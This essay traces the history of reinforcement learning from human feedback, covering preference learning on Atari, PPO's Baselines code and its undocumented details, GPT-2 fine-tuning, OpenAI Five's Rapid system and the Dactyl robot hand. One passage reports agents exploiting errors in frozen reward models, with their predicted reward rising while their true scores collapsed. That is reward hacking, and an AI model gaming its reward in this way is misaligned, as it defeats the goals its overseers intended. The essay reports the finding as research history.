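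Ibarz and colleagues therefore started by training the agent to imitate recordings of an expert. They then used up to 6,800 comparisons to train a reward model and improve on the imitation. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. OpenAI later trained InstructGPT in the same order, first to imitate written examples and then from comparisons, though the similarity doesn't show that one method came from the other.

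The 2018 experiments also made the earlier results on human feedback look somewhat less impressive. Agents trained on contractors' labels did better than those trained on synthetic labels in only one of the nine games, Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors had tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be on a promising path. The resulting rewards instead trapped the agents in unproductive, repetitive behavior, which Ibarz and colleagues called "reward pits". In Montezuma's Revenge the contractors also penalized death, which does not lower the game's own score. Hints had helped in Enduro and with the Ant robot in 2017, so their value evidently depends on the game and on the person giving them.

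Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when feedback stops. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. None of the new agents did significantly better than agents trained while the reward model was still being updated, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose during training while their true score collapsed, because they had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. When people kept labeling during training, they could mark down such behavior as soon as it became common, and the team saw no lasting exploits. The evidence covers only nine Atari games, and most of the runs used synthetic labels.

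### TRPO and A2C, not PPO

The agents trained from human preferences in June 2017 learned with TRPO and A2C, although accounts usually pair PPO with human feedback from the beginning. Like PPO, A2C is a policy gradient method that runs several copies of the agent in parallel, but it makes only one update per batch of experience and does not limit how much the policy changes.

Both algorithms used settings that had worked on ordinary rewards, except for TRPO's entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. TRPO normally relies on its limit on each update to keep the agent exploring, but this can produce too little exploration when the reward keeps changing.

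The first preference experiments took their tasks and tuned settings from research on games and control. For the robots, they also took the algorithm from which PPO descends. None of this came from OpenAI's work on Dota 2 or the robotic hand.

Ibarz and colleagues moved further away from PPO. Their agent used a form of deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action and usually takes the best one, without a policy gradient. They concluded that learned rewards work with two very different kinds of algorithm. However, their scores for preferences without demonstrations differed a good deal from those of 2017, which they attributed to the change of algorithm. The choice of algorithm affects how well an agent does, even though the reward model doesn't depend on it.

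On 3 August 2017, soon after the PPO paper, OpenAI released RL-Teacher, a public implementation of learning from human preferences for other researchers to use. According to OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, the package contained a reward predictor that could plug into any agent, a web page where people could compare clips, and three learning algorithms. Excluding those algorithms, it was less than 1,000 lines of Python. One of the algorithms was PPO, taken from Baselines, so anyone could train a PPO agent on human judgments, though OpenAI reported no results from doing so in the announcement.

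## The PPO code in OpenAI Baselines, 2017

Two years after RL-Teacher, the team that fine-tuned GPT-2 on human preferences also used PPO from Baselines. This makes the library the most concrete candidate for a software link between OpenAI's research on games and robots and its research on language.

### Why OpenAI published its implementations

OpenAI (2017) released Baselines on 24 May 2017 with DQN, DeepMind's deep Q-learning algorithm, and three of its variants. The library began as an internal effort to reproduce published results, which was hard because scores vary a lot between runs, the algorithms have many parts where bugs are easy to miss, and many papers leave out some of the tricks behind their results. OpenAI sampled ten popular reimplementations and found six with subtle bugs that users had spotted and the programmers had confirmed. Some of these bugs inflated the reported scores.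 Comparing a new algorithm with a faulty copy of an old one can suggest progress where there is none, and OpenAI hoped to prevent this by publishing code known to work.

OpenAI's own DQN program played the submarine game Seaquest badly until someone looked at the images it received and found that the conversion to grayscale had made the fish disappear. Another bug came from an ambiguous sentence in which DeepMind's researchers wrote that they clipped an error term to between −1 and 1. This could mean clipping either the quantity that training minimizes or the gradient computed from it. A program that clips the minimized quantity learns nothing from its largest errors, and at least one DQN implementation had this fault.

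Other researchers soon used the library. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* studied how much results depend on settings, random seeds and the choice of codebase, and used the Baselines versions of PPO, TRPO and two other algorithms for most of its experiments.

### PPO's release in July 2017

PPO's code entered Baselines on 20 July 2017 under the name pposgd, according to *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022). John Schulman, Filip Wolski, Prafulla Dhariwal, Alec Radford and Oleg Klimov, all at OpenAI, wrote the PPO paper.

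OpenAI had already described an earlier version of PPO that penalized large updates and adjusted the strength of the penalty during training. Schulman and colleagues noted that Nicolas Heess and colleagues had used that version to teach simulated robots to walk and run. The new version replaced the penalty with the clipped objective.

Along with the code, OpenAI released trained policies for simulated robots that users could steer from the keyboard. It also advertised for people to help build and optimize the library. Schulman and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run towards moving targets and to get up after flying cubes knocked it down. They used 128 copies of the robot in parallel, a small number compared with the thousands of machines that Rapid, OpenAI's internal training system, later used for Dota 2.

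### How PPO2 differed from the first version

The first version ran many processes in parallel and passed data between them through MPI, a standard for communication between programs. PPO2 uses a single learner that steps several copies of the game together. It gathers their screens into one batch, and the network chooses all the actions in one pass. GPUs process such batches efficiently, and OpenAI reported that PPO2 ran about three times as fast as the first version on Atari. ICLR Blog Track dates the addition of PPO2 to the repository to 16 November 2017, when OpenAI also renamed the first version PPO1.

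PPO2's Atari settings differ from those Schulman and colleagues reported in the PPO paper. With eight copies of a game and 128 steps from each, PPO2 collects 1,024 steps per round. It shuffles them, splits them into four minibatches of 256, and goes through the whole set four times, which makes 16 updates. Schulman and colleagues made three passes, or 12 updates. They also reduced the clip range from 0.1 to zero over the course of training and gave the value network's error a weight of 1, whereas PPO2 keeps the clip range at 0.1 and uses a weight of 0.5.

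### Choices that are in the code but not in the paper

The documentation of Stable Baselines, a later copy of the library that other developers maintained, lists two PPO2 modifications as "not documented by OpenAI". One is value clipping, which applies the idea behind the clipped objective to the value network:

$$L^{V}=\max\left[\left(V_{new}-V_{targ}\right)^2,\ \left(\mathrm{clip}\left(V_{new},\,V_{old}-\epsilon,\,V_{old}+\epsilon\right)-V_{targ}\right)^2\right]$$

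- V_new is the value network's current prediction for a state.
- V_old is its prediction when the program collected the rollout.
- V_targ is the estimate of future reward that the network should learn to predict.
- ε is the clip range, the same setting that the policy uses.

If the old prediction was 0.5, the target is 1.0, ε is 0.2 and training has already moved the prediction to 0.9, the first term is (0.9 − 1.0)², or 0.01. The second term limits the prediction to 0.7, which gives (0.7 − 1.0)², or 0.09. The loss uses the larger term, which stays at 0.09 if the prediction moves from 0.9 to 0.95, so this step no longer pushes the prediction up.

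Value clipping depends on the scale of the rewards. In the policy's objective, a clipping range of 0.2 means a 20 percent change in a probability, but for the value network it means 0.2 points of reward, which is almost nothing in a game whose scores run into the hundreds. The Baselines code for Atari reduces every reward to +1, 0 or −1, and the code for robots divides rewards by a running measure of their spread.

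The other modification is advantage normalization, in which PPO2 subtracts the minibatch's average advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. If four actions have estimated advantages of +5, +1, 0 and −2, the average is +1 and the normalized values are about +1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18. The second action did slightly better than the value network predicted, but it no longer contributes to the policy gradient because its advantage equals the average. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change the normalized values, as long as the value network's predictions also grew tenfold.

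ICLR Blog Track counted 37 such details in all, including these:

- Gradient clipping: if the combined gradient of the policy and value networks has a norm above 0.5, the program scales it down to 0.5.
- Starting weights: the policy's last layer starts with very small weights, so at first all the actions have nearly equal probabilities.
- Adam's epsilon: Adam, the optimizer that applies the updates, uses a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. PPO2 fixes it at 0.00001, a thousand times the default in PyTorch, and gives the user no way to change it.
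- Fire on reset: in Atari games that stand still until the player fires, a small program presses the button at the start. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind staff could say where it came from.

OpenAI had founded the library partly because papers leave out tricks of this kind. In Spinning Up, its later teaching material, OpenAI wrote that learning to write reinforcement learning programs is painful partly because papers omit or obscure key design details.

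### How much the undocumented choices matter

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, found that choices of this kind account for most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO. When they gave both algorithms the same implementation details, PPO's clipped objective did about as well as TRPO's. This weakens the 2017 case that the clip explains PPO's better scores. It does not undermine Schulman and colleagues' finding that training without any limit went badly wrong, since that test compared versions of their own program. Some limit on each update clearly helps, and the clip is a simple way to impose one.

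Later tests gave little support to the two modifications that Stable Baselines lists, value clipping and advantage normalization. Engstrom and colleagues found no evidence that value clipping helps. Andrychowicz and colleagues, who compared dozens of such choices in 2021, found that it hurts and that normalizing advantages in each minibatch makes little difference. In their tests, rescaling observations and starting with nearly equal probabilities helped a great deal, and gradient clipping helped a little. Engstrom and colleagues reported a large effect from scaling the rewards. Both teams worked with simulated robots, so their rankings may not hold for Atari games, let alone for text.

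The library's own results also changed from version to version. ICLR Blog Track collected these average scores after 10 million steps of training:

| Version | Breakout | Pong | BeamRider |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, from the July 2017 paper | 275 | 20.7 | 1,590 |
| PPO2, October 2018 | 114 | 13.7 | 1,299 |
| PPO2, January 2020 | 409 | 20.6 | 2,628 |

All three programs implement the same published algorithm, but the last one scores more than three times as high on Breakout as the version from fifteen months earlier. The name PPO2 therefore refers to several programs of different quality.

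### From PPO2 to GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they trained GPT-2 with "the PPO2 version" of the algorithm, and they cited Baselines as Dhariwal et al., 2017. They reported the settings they chose and used the defaults for the rest. Those defaults are in OpenAI's *ppo2.py*, the file that runs PPO2's training loop.

| Setting | PPO2 default | GPT-2, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 |
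| Minibatches per pass | 4 | 1 |
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0000141 for style tasks, 0.00000707 for summaries |

The learning rate was 21 times lower than the default for the style tasks and 42 times lower for the summaries. Ziegler and colleagues changed the discount factor to 1 so that the reward model's score, which came only after the text was finished, would count equally for every token. In the style tasks, GPT-2 wrote 24 tokens, and with PPO2's default discount the score would have counted only 79 percent as much at the first token as at the last.

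OpenAI published the code for this work as lm-human-preferences. The public version works only when people give all their labels before training, and only with the smallest GPT-2. The best comparison with Baselines is Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), in which Shengyi Huang and two co-authors ran the original program and rewrote it in PyTorch. On the style tasks, their version produced nearly the same learning curves as the original, so they probably identified the details that matter there. They did not try to reproduce the summarization results, because training was slow and brittle.

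Much of PPO2 survived the move to language:

- Value clipping works as it does in PPO2. Hugging Face traced it to the corresponding lines in Baselines.
- The program normalizes advantages in each minibatch.
- It shuffles the batch before each of its four passes.
- The learning rate falls steadily to zero, as in PPO2's settings for Atari and robots.

Value clipping is especially good evidence that the language researchers built on the Baselines code. It is missing from the 2017 paper, so a team working from the paper alone would have had no reason to include it. They kept it despite little or no proven benefit, as people do when they build on existing code.

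Most of the changes concern the reward. PPO2 needs a reward at every step, as in a game, but the reward model gives only one score, at the end of the text. The new code adds a KL penalty at every token. It subtracts the token's log probability under the original GPT-2 from its log probability under the current policy, multiplies the difference by a coefficient β, and subtracts the result from the reward. Suppose the reward model scores a three-token reply at 0.4, β is 0.15, and the differences are −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64. The rewards for the three tokens are then about +0.05, +0.01 and +0.30. The code also rescales the rewards within each minibatch without shifting their average, whereas Baselines used a running measure of their spread.

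The code can adjust β during training to hold the policy at a chosen distance from GPT-2. β rises by up to about 2 percent per step if the policy strays too far, and falls if it stays too close. Schulman and colleagues had described a similar mechanism in the PPO paper, which doubled or halved β, but their penalty measured the distance from the policy just before the latest update, while the language code measures the distance from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues credited their KL constraint to earlier work by Jaques and colleagues on fine-tuning sequence models, not to PPO.

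By default, Baselines used one network for both the policy and the value predictions, and lm-human-preferences does the same with GPT-2. The value predictions come from a small extra layer whose weights all start at zero.

Small optimizer details also affected language models. Hugging Face found that PyTorch and TensorFlow use Adam's epsilon differently, so the same setting gives larger updates in PyTorch early in training. After two rounds of training, no token's probability had risen by more than 23 percent with OpenAI's TensorFlow program, but one had risen by 81 percent with PyTorch's Adam, and clipping took effect more than four times as often. The problem was worse with a larger model.

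### Who worked on both

The library's suggested citation names ten authors. Four of them, Schulman, Radford, Dhariwal and Klimov, also wrote the PPO paper. The other six are Szymon Sidor, Matthias Plappert, Christopher Hesse, Peter Zhokhov, Alex Nichol and Yuhuai Wu. The table compares this list with the author lists of the PPO paper, the 2019 paper on OpenAI Five, the 2018 paper on Dactyl, the GPT-2 paper and the main papers on human feedback from 2017 to 2022.

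| Baselines author | PPO | OpenAI Five | Dactyl | GPT-2 | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhariwal | yes | | | | |
| Hesse | | yes | | | |
| Klimov | yes | | | | |
| Nichol | | | | | |
| Plappert | | | yes | | |
| Radford | yes | | | yes | 2019, 2020 |
| Schulman | yes | | | | 2022 (InstructGPT) |
| Sidor | | yes | yes | | |
| Yuhuai Wu | | | | | |
| Zhokhov | | | | | |

Radford is the clearest bridge. He co-wrote the PPO paper, worked on Baselines, was the first author of the GPT-2 paper and co-wrote the 2019 paper that joined PPO to GPT-2. Schulman was also an author of both the PPO paper and the library, but his name is on none of the human-feedback papers until InstructGPT in 2022. (The Wu on the 2019 paper is Jeffrey Wu, not Yuhuai Wu.)

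Neither Radford nor Schulman was an author of the OpenAI Five or Dactyl papers. Hesse, Plappert and Sidor, the Baselines authors who worked on those projects, do not appear on the papers on human feedback. Wolski, the only PPO author not on the Baselines list, went on to OpenAI Five. By 2019 the PPO group had split in two directions, and the language work can be traced to PPO and Baselines without going through the Dota 2 or robotic hand projects.

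Author lists don't show who wrote the PPO part of lm-human-preferences, though, and they leave out people who gave advice. About 120 people have contributed code to Baselines, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

### The library since 2020

The ICLR Blog Track reported in 2022 that OpenAI had last merged a change into Baselines on 31 January 2020. According to the project's front page, as copied by Ecosyste.ms in May 2025, users could still expect bug fixes and minor updates. The repository then had 503 open issues, and OpenAI had not formally archived it. PPO1 was still there, labelled "obsolete version, left here temporarily", more than seven years after PPO2 had replaced it. The main branch needs TensorFlow 1.14 or older.

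Most users have moved to successors. Stable Baselines' developers have also stopped adding to it and direct users to Stable-Baselines3. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, another popular collection, closely follow the last version of PPO2.

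## OpenAI Five and the case for scale, 2016–2019

While many researchers used Baselines to run PPO on small problems, a team at OpenAI ran the algorithm on thousands of machines to play Dota 2. The project produced OpenAI Five and Rapid, the system that trained it. It also helped convince OpenAI's leaders that computing power mattered more than new algorithms, and that donations could not pay for enough of it. Some of the same people worked on both Dota 2 and language models, so they could clearly have carried that belief from one to the other. The evidence that the work on language models also used Rapid is much weaker.

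### From one player to five

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the other base's ancient, a building. Each player controls one hero, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that acts on every fourth frame makes about 20,000 decisions in that time, compared with 80 moves in a typical chess game.

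Accounts differ on who chose Dota. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who ran its robotics team, said in an interview that he thought Elon Musk had suggested it. He said the reason was that progress on a very complicated game would be undeniable, according to a transcript gwern posted on Reddit. Greg Brockman, who was chief technology officer during the project, testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Dota had been his idea (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026).

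The team began with the one-on-one version of Dota 2. By July 2017 its bot could beat OpenAI's best test player, who ranked in the top 30 in North America, but people could still defeat it by using unusual tactics. On 11 August it beat professionals in public. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) named Dendi as the opponent and noted that the restricted conditions differed from those of real competitions.

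In June 2018 OpenAI announced that five copies of its network, playing together as OpenAI Five, had started to beat amateur teams. The training run that produced the champion version began on 30 June 2018 and ended on 22 April 2019. During that run, in August 2018, OpenAI Five lost at The International, Dota 2's yearly championship. TechCentral reported that OpenAI attributed the difference between that defeat and the later victory to extra training.

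On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat Team OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. A few days later OpenAI let the public play against it. The agent won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, though human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. It lost 42 games to 29 teams.

OpenAI Five never played the full game. It supported 17 of the 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided which items each hero bought and the order in which it learned its abilities. In December 2018 Sam Altman told Musk that the final tournament would be "on an unrestricted game", so the restricted version fell short of the plan. OpenAI Five still showed superhuman play in a version of Dota that professionals recognized and prepared for, which is a stronger result than the one-on-one win.

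### How Rapid divided the work

PPO2 played and learned in a single program, which works well when a game is a small Atari simulation. Dota is much heavier. The game engine runs on ordinary processors (CPUs), while the neural network runs best on GPUs, and neither should have to wait for the other. Rapid therefore gave each job to its own group of machines:

| Machines | Job | Rough share of the cost |
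|---|---|---|
| Rollout machines (CPUs) | Run the Dota games | 30% |
| Forward-pass machines (GPUs) | Choose each hero's actions | 30% |
| Optimizer machines (GPUs) | Update the policy | 30% |
| Controller, evaluation and other overhead | Store the latest weights, keep the records of the run, test the agent | 10% |

One cycle works like this:

1. A rollout machine sends what the heroes can observe to the forward-pass GPUs. These handle about 60 requests at a time and send back actions.
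2. After 256 steps, or about 34 seconds of play, the rollout machine sends its record to the optimizers without waiting for the game to end.
3. Each optimizer GPU calculates an update from a random sample of the records it has received. The GPUs average their results and all apply the same update.
4. After 32 updates, the optimizers send the new weights to the controller, and the forward-pass machines fetch them from there.

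OpenAI Five's latest policy played against itself in 80 percent of training games and against older versions in the rest, so that it practiced against more than one style.

The short records in the second step solved an early problem. Rollout machines at first sent only complete games, which could take two hours because the simulation ran at about half speed. By the time the data arrived, the policy had been updated thousands of times, and the changes computed from that data were often useless or destructive. PPO's objective compares the new policy with the one that played the game, so it depends on the two staying close. In later experiments, learning slowed significantly when the data was only eight versions old, a delay of a few minutes.

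PPO can train several times on each rollout, but the team also found that in Dota, using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from learning to play competently. The final system used each sample about once. When Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 the same year, they instead kept the default of four passes from PPO2 in OpenAI Baselines.

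### How large the run was

By the day of the OG match, training had used 770±50 petaflop/s-days of computing, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The figure covers only the optimizer GPUs. It excludes failed experiments and the machines that ran the games and chose the actions, which cost about twice as much as the optimizers.

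The policy had about 159 million parameters at the end, up from 43 million at the start, and most of them sat in one large recurrent layer that served as the agent's memory. At the peak, 1,536 optimizer GPUs each processed 120 samples of 16 time steps:

$$1536 \times 120 \times 16 = 2{,}949{,}120 \text{ time steps per batch}$$

In the tests that introduced PPO, Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots for a million time steps per run. A single update of OpenAI Five could use almost three times as many, and each of those steps included the decisions of five heroes.

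During the ten-month run, Valve, the game's publisher, changed the rules and the team kept adding features. Starting again after every change would have cost too much, so the team used techniques it called surgery, which alter a network's shape without altering its behavior. To widen a layer, for example, it gave the new units random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. The next layer then received the same signal as before, and further training could gradually put the new units to use. The team performed more than twenty surgeries. One of them, eight days before the OG match, moved the agent to a new version of Dota.

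Afterwards the team trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and the code. Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days over two months and won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Reaching a champion's level took about a fifth of the computing OpenAI Five had used. OpenAI Five used much of the rest while the team was still working out what to train.

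### PPO first, then scale

Zaremba recalled that even before the Dota project, some people at OpenAI had said reinforcement learning might be a dead end. When the project began, nobody knew how to approach the game. The team considered other policy gradient methods, Q-learning and evolutionary strategies, which try out random changes to the network's weights and keep what works. PPO was the first to show any learning progress, and the team stayed with it. When the five-player version appeared, Irpan (2018), a machine learning blogger outside the company, found it interesting that plain PPO was "just good enough so far" and was most surprised by how far ahead the agent had to plan.

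Long time horizons had been the main reason to expect failure. The team expressed PPO's discount factor γ as a horizon in game time:

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

- H is roughly how far into the future rewards still affect the agent's decisions.
- T is the game time that passes in one step, 0.133 seconds.

With PPO2's default discount factor of 0.99, H is about 13 seconds, which is too short for almost any plan in a 45-minute game. OpenAI Five trained with horizons of minutes. When the team continued training a skilled agent with horizons longer than its original 180 seconds, it played better, up to the longest horizons tested, between 6 and 12 minutes. Many researchers, including those at OpenAI, had expected learning over such long horizons to need a new kind of algorithm, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the agent sets goals for another. After the OG match,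 OpenAI (2019) wrote that scale was the fundamental improvement it had needed.

Zaremba drew the same lesson, calling it a big surprise that "methods that already exist, with appropriate scale work extremely well". Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who set the project's research direction, had built the first version of Rapid to show the benefits of large-scale computing in reinforcement learning. Brockman told the court in 2026 that Pachocki's first bot had trained on 16 CPU cores, and that the team then doubled the number of cores every week and "the AI got 2x better", with no end to the gains. In 2018 he had told Quartz that an AI that can explore will learn, "given enough time".

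In the team's own small experiments, which covered the early part of training, a batch eight times larger reached a given level of skill only about 2.5 times as fast, short of the proportional gain the team had hoped for. The team suspected that the benefit grows as the agent improves, and it had not adjusted other settings, such as the learning rate, to suit each batch size. Even so, Brockman's account of skill doubling with every doubling of hardware is best read as his memory of an exciting few weeks.

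The team concluded from experiments on old and reused data that data quality matters even more than the amount of computing. More machines helped because Rapid kept the data fresh.

The victory also depended on a reward that the team wrote by hand. Because winning a game is a very rare signal, the agent also earned points for things like collecting resources, and lost points when the opposing team earned them. Team members chose these rewards from their knowledge of Dota, and the agent needed them to learn. The first choice worked fairly well and needed only minor changes. OpenAI Five thus succeeded with the kind of reward that Clark and Amodei had warned about after CoastRunners. In Dota, rewarding progress that good players also seek turned out to be a usable guide to winning, and the team could check it against an objective result, which a summary of a news article doesn't have.

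The evidence for scale is therefore strong, but the evidence for PPO is weaker. The team did not train the rejected algorithms at full size, and it acknowledged that it had made many design choices, some of them major, for historical reasons or after only preliminary tests. The project shows that PPO worked at scale, but not that it was the best algorithm for Dota, and it provides even less evidence that PPO was the best for text.

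### Computing power and money

Emails that OpenAI (2024) published in its legal dispute with Musk show how quickly its leaders changed their view of large-scale computing. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk that powerful ideas come from top people and that large clusters "play a less important role". In June 2017 he wrote that 95 percent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. He gave the example of Dota, where each experiment already used more than 1,000 cores for the one-on-one game with very small networks, and said the five-on-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger.

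A month later Sutskever asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. The hardware would cost up to \$12 million, and running it for a year would cost another \$5–6 million. He estimated that OpenAI could ultimately build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, with less than \$10 billion in hardware.

Besides Dota, he pointed to Google, which had used a hundred times the usual computing power to design an image classifier, and to Facebook, which had trained a large image network on 256 GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency. But Dota was the case OpenAI's staff could observe themselves, week by week.

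This raised the question of money. On 13 July 2017 Brockman reported that a meeting with Musk had turned to whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit. Four weeks later, on the night of the one-on-one victory, Musk wrote to the founders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

Infobae's *La historia de la salida de Musk de OpenAI, según su CEO* (2026), based on Brockman's testimony, reports that the win convinced the team that computing power was vital and that philanthropy alone could not pay for it. But the emails suggest that the founders were largely convinced before the match, and that the win persuaded them to act.

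Six weeks of negotiation followed. Brockman testified that the founders were trying to raise hundreds of millions or billions of dollars for computing, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). They discussed a for-profit subsidiary, a combination with Tesla and a cryptocurrency offering, but the talks collapsed over Musk's demand for control. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, a month before the OG match.

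Both sides had reasons to tell this story in a way that favored them. OpenAI selected the emails it published, and Brockman was defending a corporate change that had given him a stake worth about \$30 billion. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, but KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the company's lawyers had argued, among other things, that Musk sued too late. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of Dota's part in the decision. The 2017 emails are better evidence than the testimony because their writers were asking for GPUs, not preparing for a trial.

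In those emails, scale meant bigger simulations, not bigger language models. Sutskever called self-play a "key path to AGI" and expected researchers to find the right algorithm in a competitive simulation with many agents. In January 2018 Brockman still called self-play OpenAI's "credible path", and he thought Dota and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had validated it.

In a December 2018 email, Altman told Musk that OpenAI would "call model-free RL complete" after a final Dota tournament. Model-free reinforcement learning methods, such as PPO, learn to act without first learning to predict how their environment will respond. After the tournament, part of the Dota team would try to solve the one-on-one game again with model-based methods. Altman also reported fast progress on language and hoped for "a good dialogue bot" in the following year. OpenAI's leaders still believed in scale when they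 turned from self-play to language.

### What reached the work on language

Brockman made the most general claim for the technology on the day of the OG match. "Our learning code doesn't know it's meant for Dota," he told the audience, and he expected similar technology in products from care robots to creative assistants. In *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, he cited the robotic hand Dactyl, which OpenAI had also trained with Rapid, as proof. His remark about the learning code is a fair description of PPO and Rapid's optimizers, but the project as a whole needed its own game interface, observations, rewards and network design. Zaremba thought that the amount of Dota-specific work had been "more than optimal". In their paper, the developers made a narrower prediction than Brockman's, that their methods would solve any continuous zero-sum contest between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies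 could run in parallel. That prediction does not cover tasks such as writing summaries that people like.

The Dota paper shares none of its 25 authors with the 2019 paper on GPT-2 and human preferences or the 2020 paper on summarization, so the author lists show no direct handover to the human-feedback projects. The acknowledgements do show contact between the groups, mostly in the form of help given to the Dota team. That team thanked Paul Christiano and Alec Radford, who both worked on the two human-feedback papers, for technical discussions. Radford also commented on drafts and tested the bot as a player. OpenAI Five's training used a library of fast GPU routines that he had written with Scott Gray and Durk Kingma in 2017.

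Amodei was another contact. In 2018 he, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and the OpenAI Dota team co-authored a study of how large a training batch can usefully be. The Dota developers had based their hope of proportional gains on that study. It treated batch size as a general question about training neural networks, so this part of the Dota experience could be useful for any large model.

Staff who had run large clusters could move to language models more easily than the software could. Christopher Berner and Chris Hesse had helped build the one-on-one training system, and Gray had worked on OpenAI Five. All three, along with Sutskever, co-wrote the 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's next large language model after GPT-2. So did Radford, Amodei and Daniel Ziegler, first author on the GPT-2 preference paper. By 2020, people from the Dota and human feedback projects were working on the same language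 model. Pachocki and Sidor, the two people most responsible for Rapid, returned to reinforcement learning only later, when they applied it to language models in OpenAI's reasoning models.

OpenAI's published accounts connect Rapid with Dota, Dactyl and the hide-and-seek agents, but not with language models. OpenAI may have used Rapid for language models without saying so, but the system's design is another reason to doubt it, at least for the early work. Rapid was built to keep the optimizers supplied with fresh data from thousands of slow games, and running the games accounted for nearly a third of its cost. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on short texts involved no game engine or hour-long episodes.

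## The robotic hand Dactyl, 2017–2019

OpenAI's robotics team, led by Wojciech Zaremba, also used Rapid. In May 2017 the team set out to make a human-shaped robotic hand solve a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI explained in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) that the team chose this goal because it believed such skill would lay the foundation for general-purpose robots. The team planned to train the hand entirely in simulation and then run the policy on the real hand without further training.

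By July 2017 a simulated hand could solve a Rubik's Cube, but a real one took two more years. Reinforcement learning needs millions of attempts, far too many for a physical robot, so the team trained in simulation. But no simulator matches reality, and the team's treated every part as rigid, while the real hand has rubber fingertips and tendons that stretch. A policy that relies on the simulator's errors fails on the robot.

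### Turning a block, 2018

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) described the first version that worked on the real hand, which OpenAI called Dactyl. The hand has to turn a block lying on its palm to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a target orientation, and then a new target appears. The trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target or reaches 50 targets.

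Dactyl used two separately trained neural networks. A vision network estimated the block's position and orientation from three cameras. The policy took that estimate and the positions of the fingertips, which a motion-capture system tracked. About 12 times a second it chose how far to move each of 20 joints, with 11 options per joint. The reward at each step was

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

where d is the angle, in radians, that still separates the block from its target. Turning the block from 1.0 to 0.9 radians away earned 0.1, and letting it slip back cost 0.1. Rocking it back and forth therefore gained nothing, unlike circling in CoastRunners. Reaching a target earned 5 points more, and a drop cost 20. The team wrote this reward by hand and used no demonstrations or human judgments. It could do so because the simulator always knows the exact angle.

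To get from simulation to reality, the team used domain randomization, which means training in many inaccurate simulations instead of one carefully matched to the real hand. For each episode, the program set the weights of the block and the parts of the hand to between 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, and varied friction by up to 30 percent either way. It also added sensor noise, delays and small random pushes. For the vision network, it varied the lighting, camera positions and materials. A policy that works under all these variations has a good chance of working on the real hand, which is in effect one more variation.

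The policy had a memory, so it could adapt to the variation of the environment it was in. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could in 80 percent of cases tell from the state of the memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

They then ran ten trials of each version on the real hand:

| Version | Median targets reached in a row |
|---|---|
| Full system, with tracking markers on the block | 13 |
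| Block located by the cameras alone | 11.5 |
| Policy without memory | 3.5 |
| No variation in physical properties | 2 |
| No randomization of any kind | 0 |
| Eight-sided prism instead of a block | 5 |

In simulation the full system's median was 50, the maximum, so a large gap remained between simulation and the real hand. Single trials of the same policy on the real hand ranged from 1 to 50. But the hand clearly needed randomization to work. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told MIT Technology Review, in *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*, that she was "kind of amazed" by the 2018 results. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) described performance with the prism as high, which was a little generous because the median was less than half the block's. With a sphere the hand managed only a few rotations in a row.

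Randomization also made training take longer. Learning to turn the block in a single simulation took about 3 years of simulated experience, or 1.5 hours of computing. With every randomization switched on, it took about 100 years, or 50 hours.

### Automatic domain randomization

The team had chosen the 2018 ranges by hand over months of trial and error, and the results did not last. When it ran the same policy again in 2019, after changes to the robot, the median fell from 13 targets to 2. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, therefore introduced automatic domain randomization (ADR), which sets the ranges during training:

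1. Every property, such as the size of the cube, has a lower and an upper limit. At first both equal a value calibrated to the real robot, so there is only one environment.
2. In some episodes the program fixes one property at one of its limits, draws the others at random, and records how many targets the policy reaches.
3. Once it has enough of these results, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, the program moves that limit outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, the limit moves back in.
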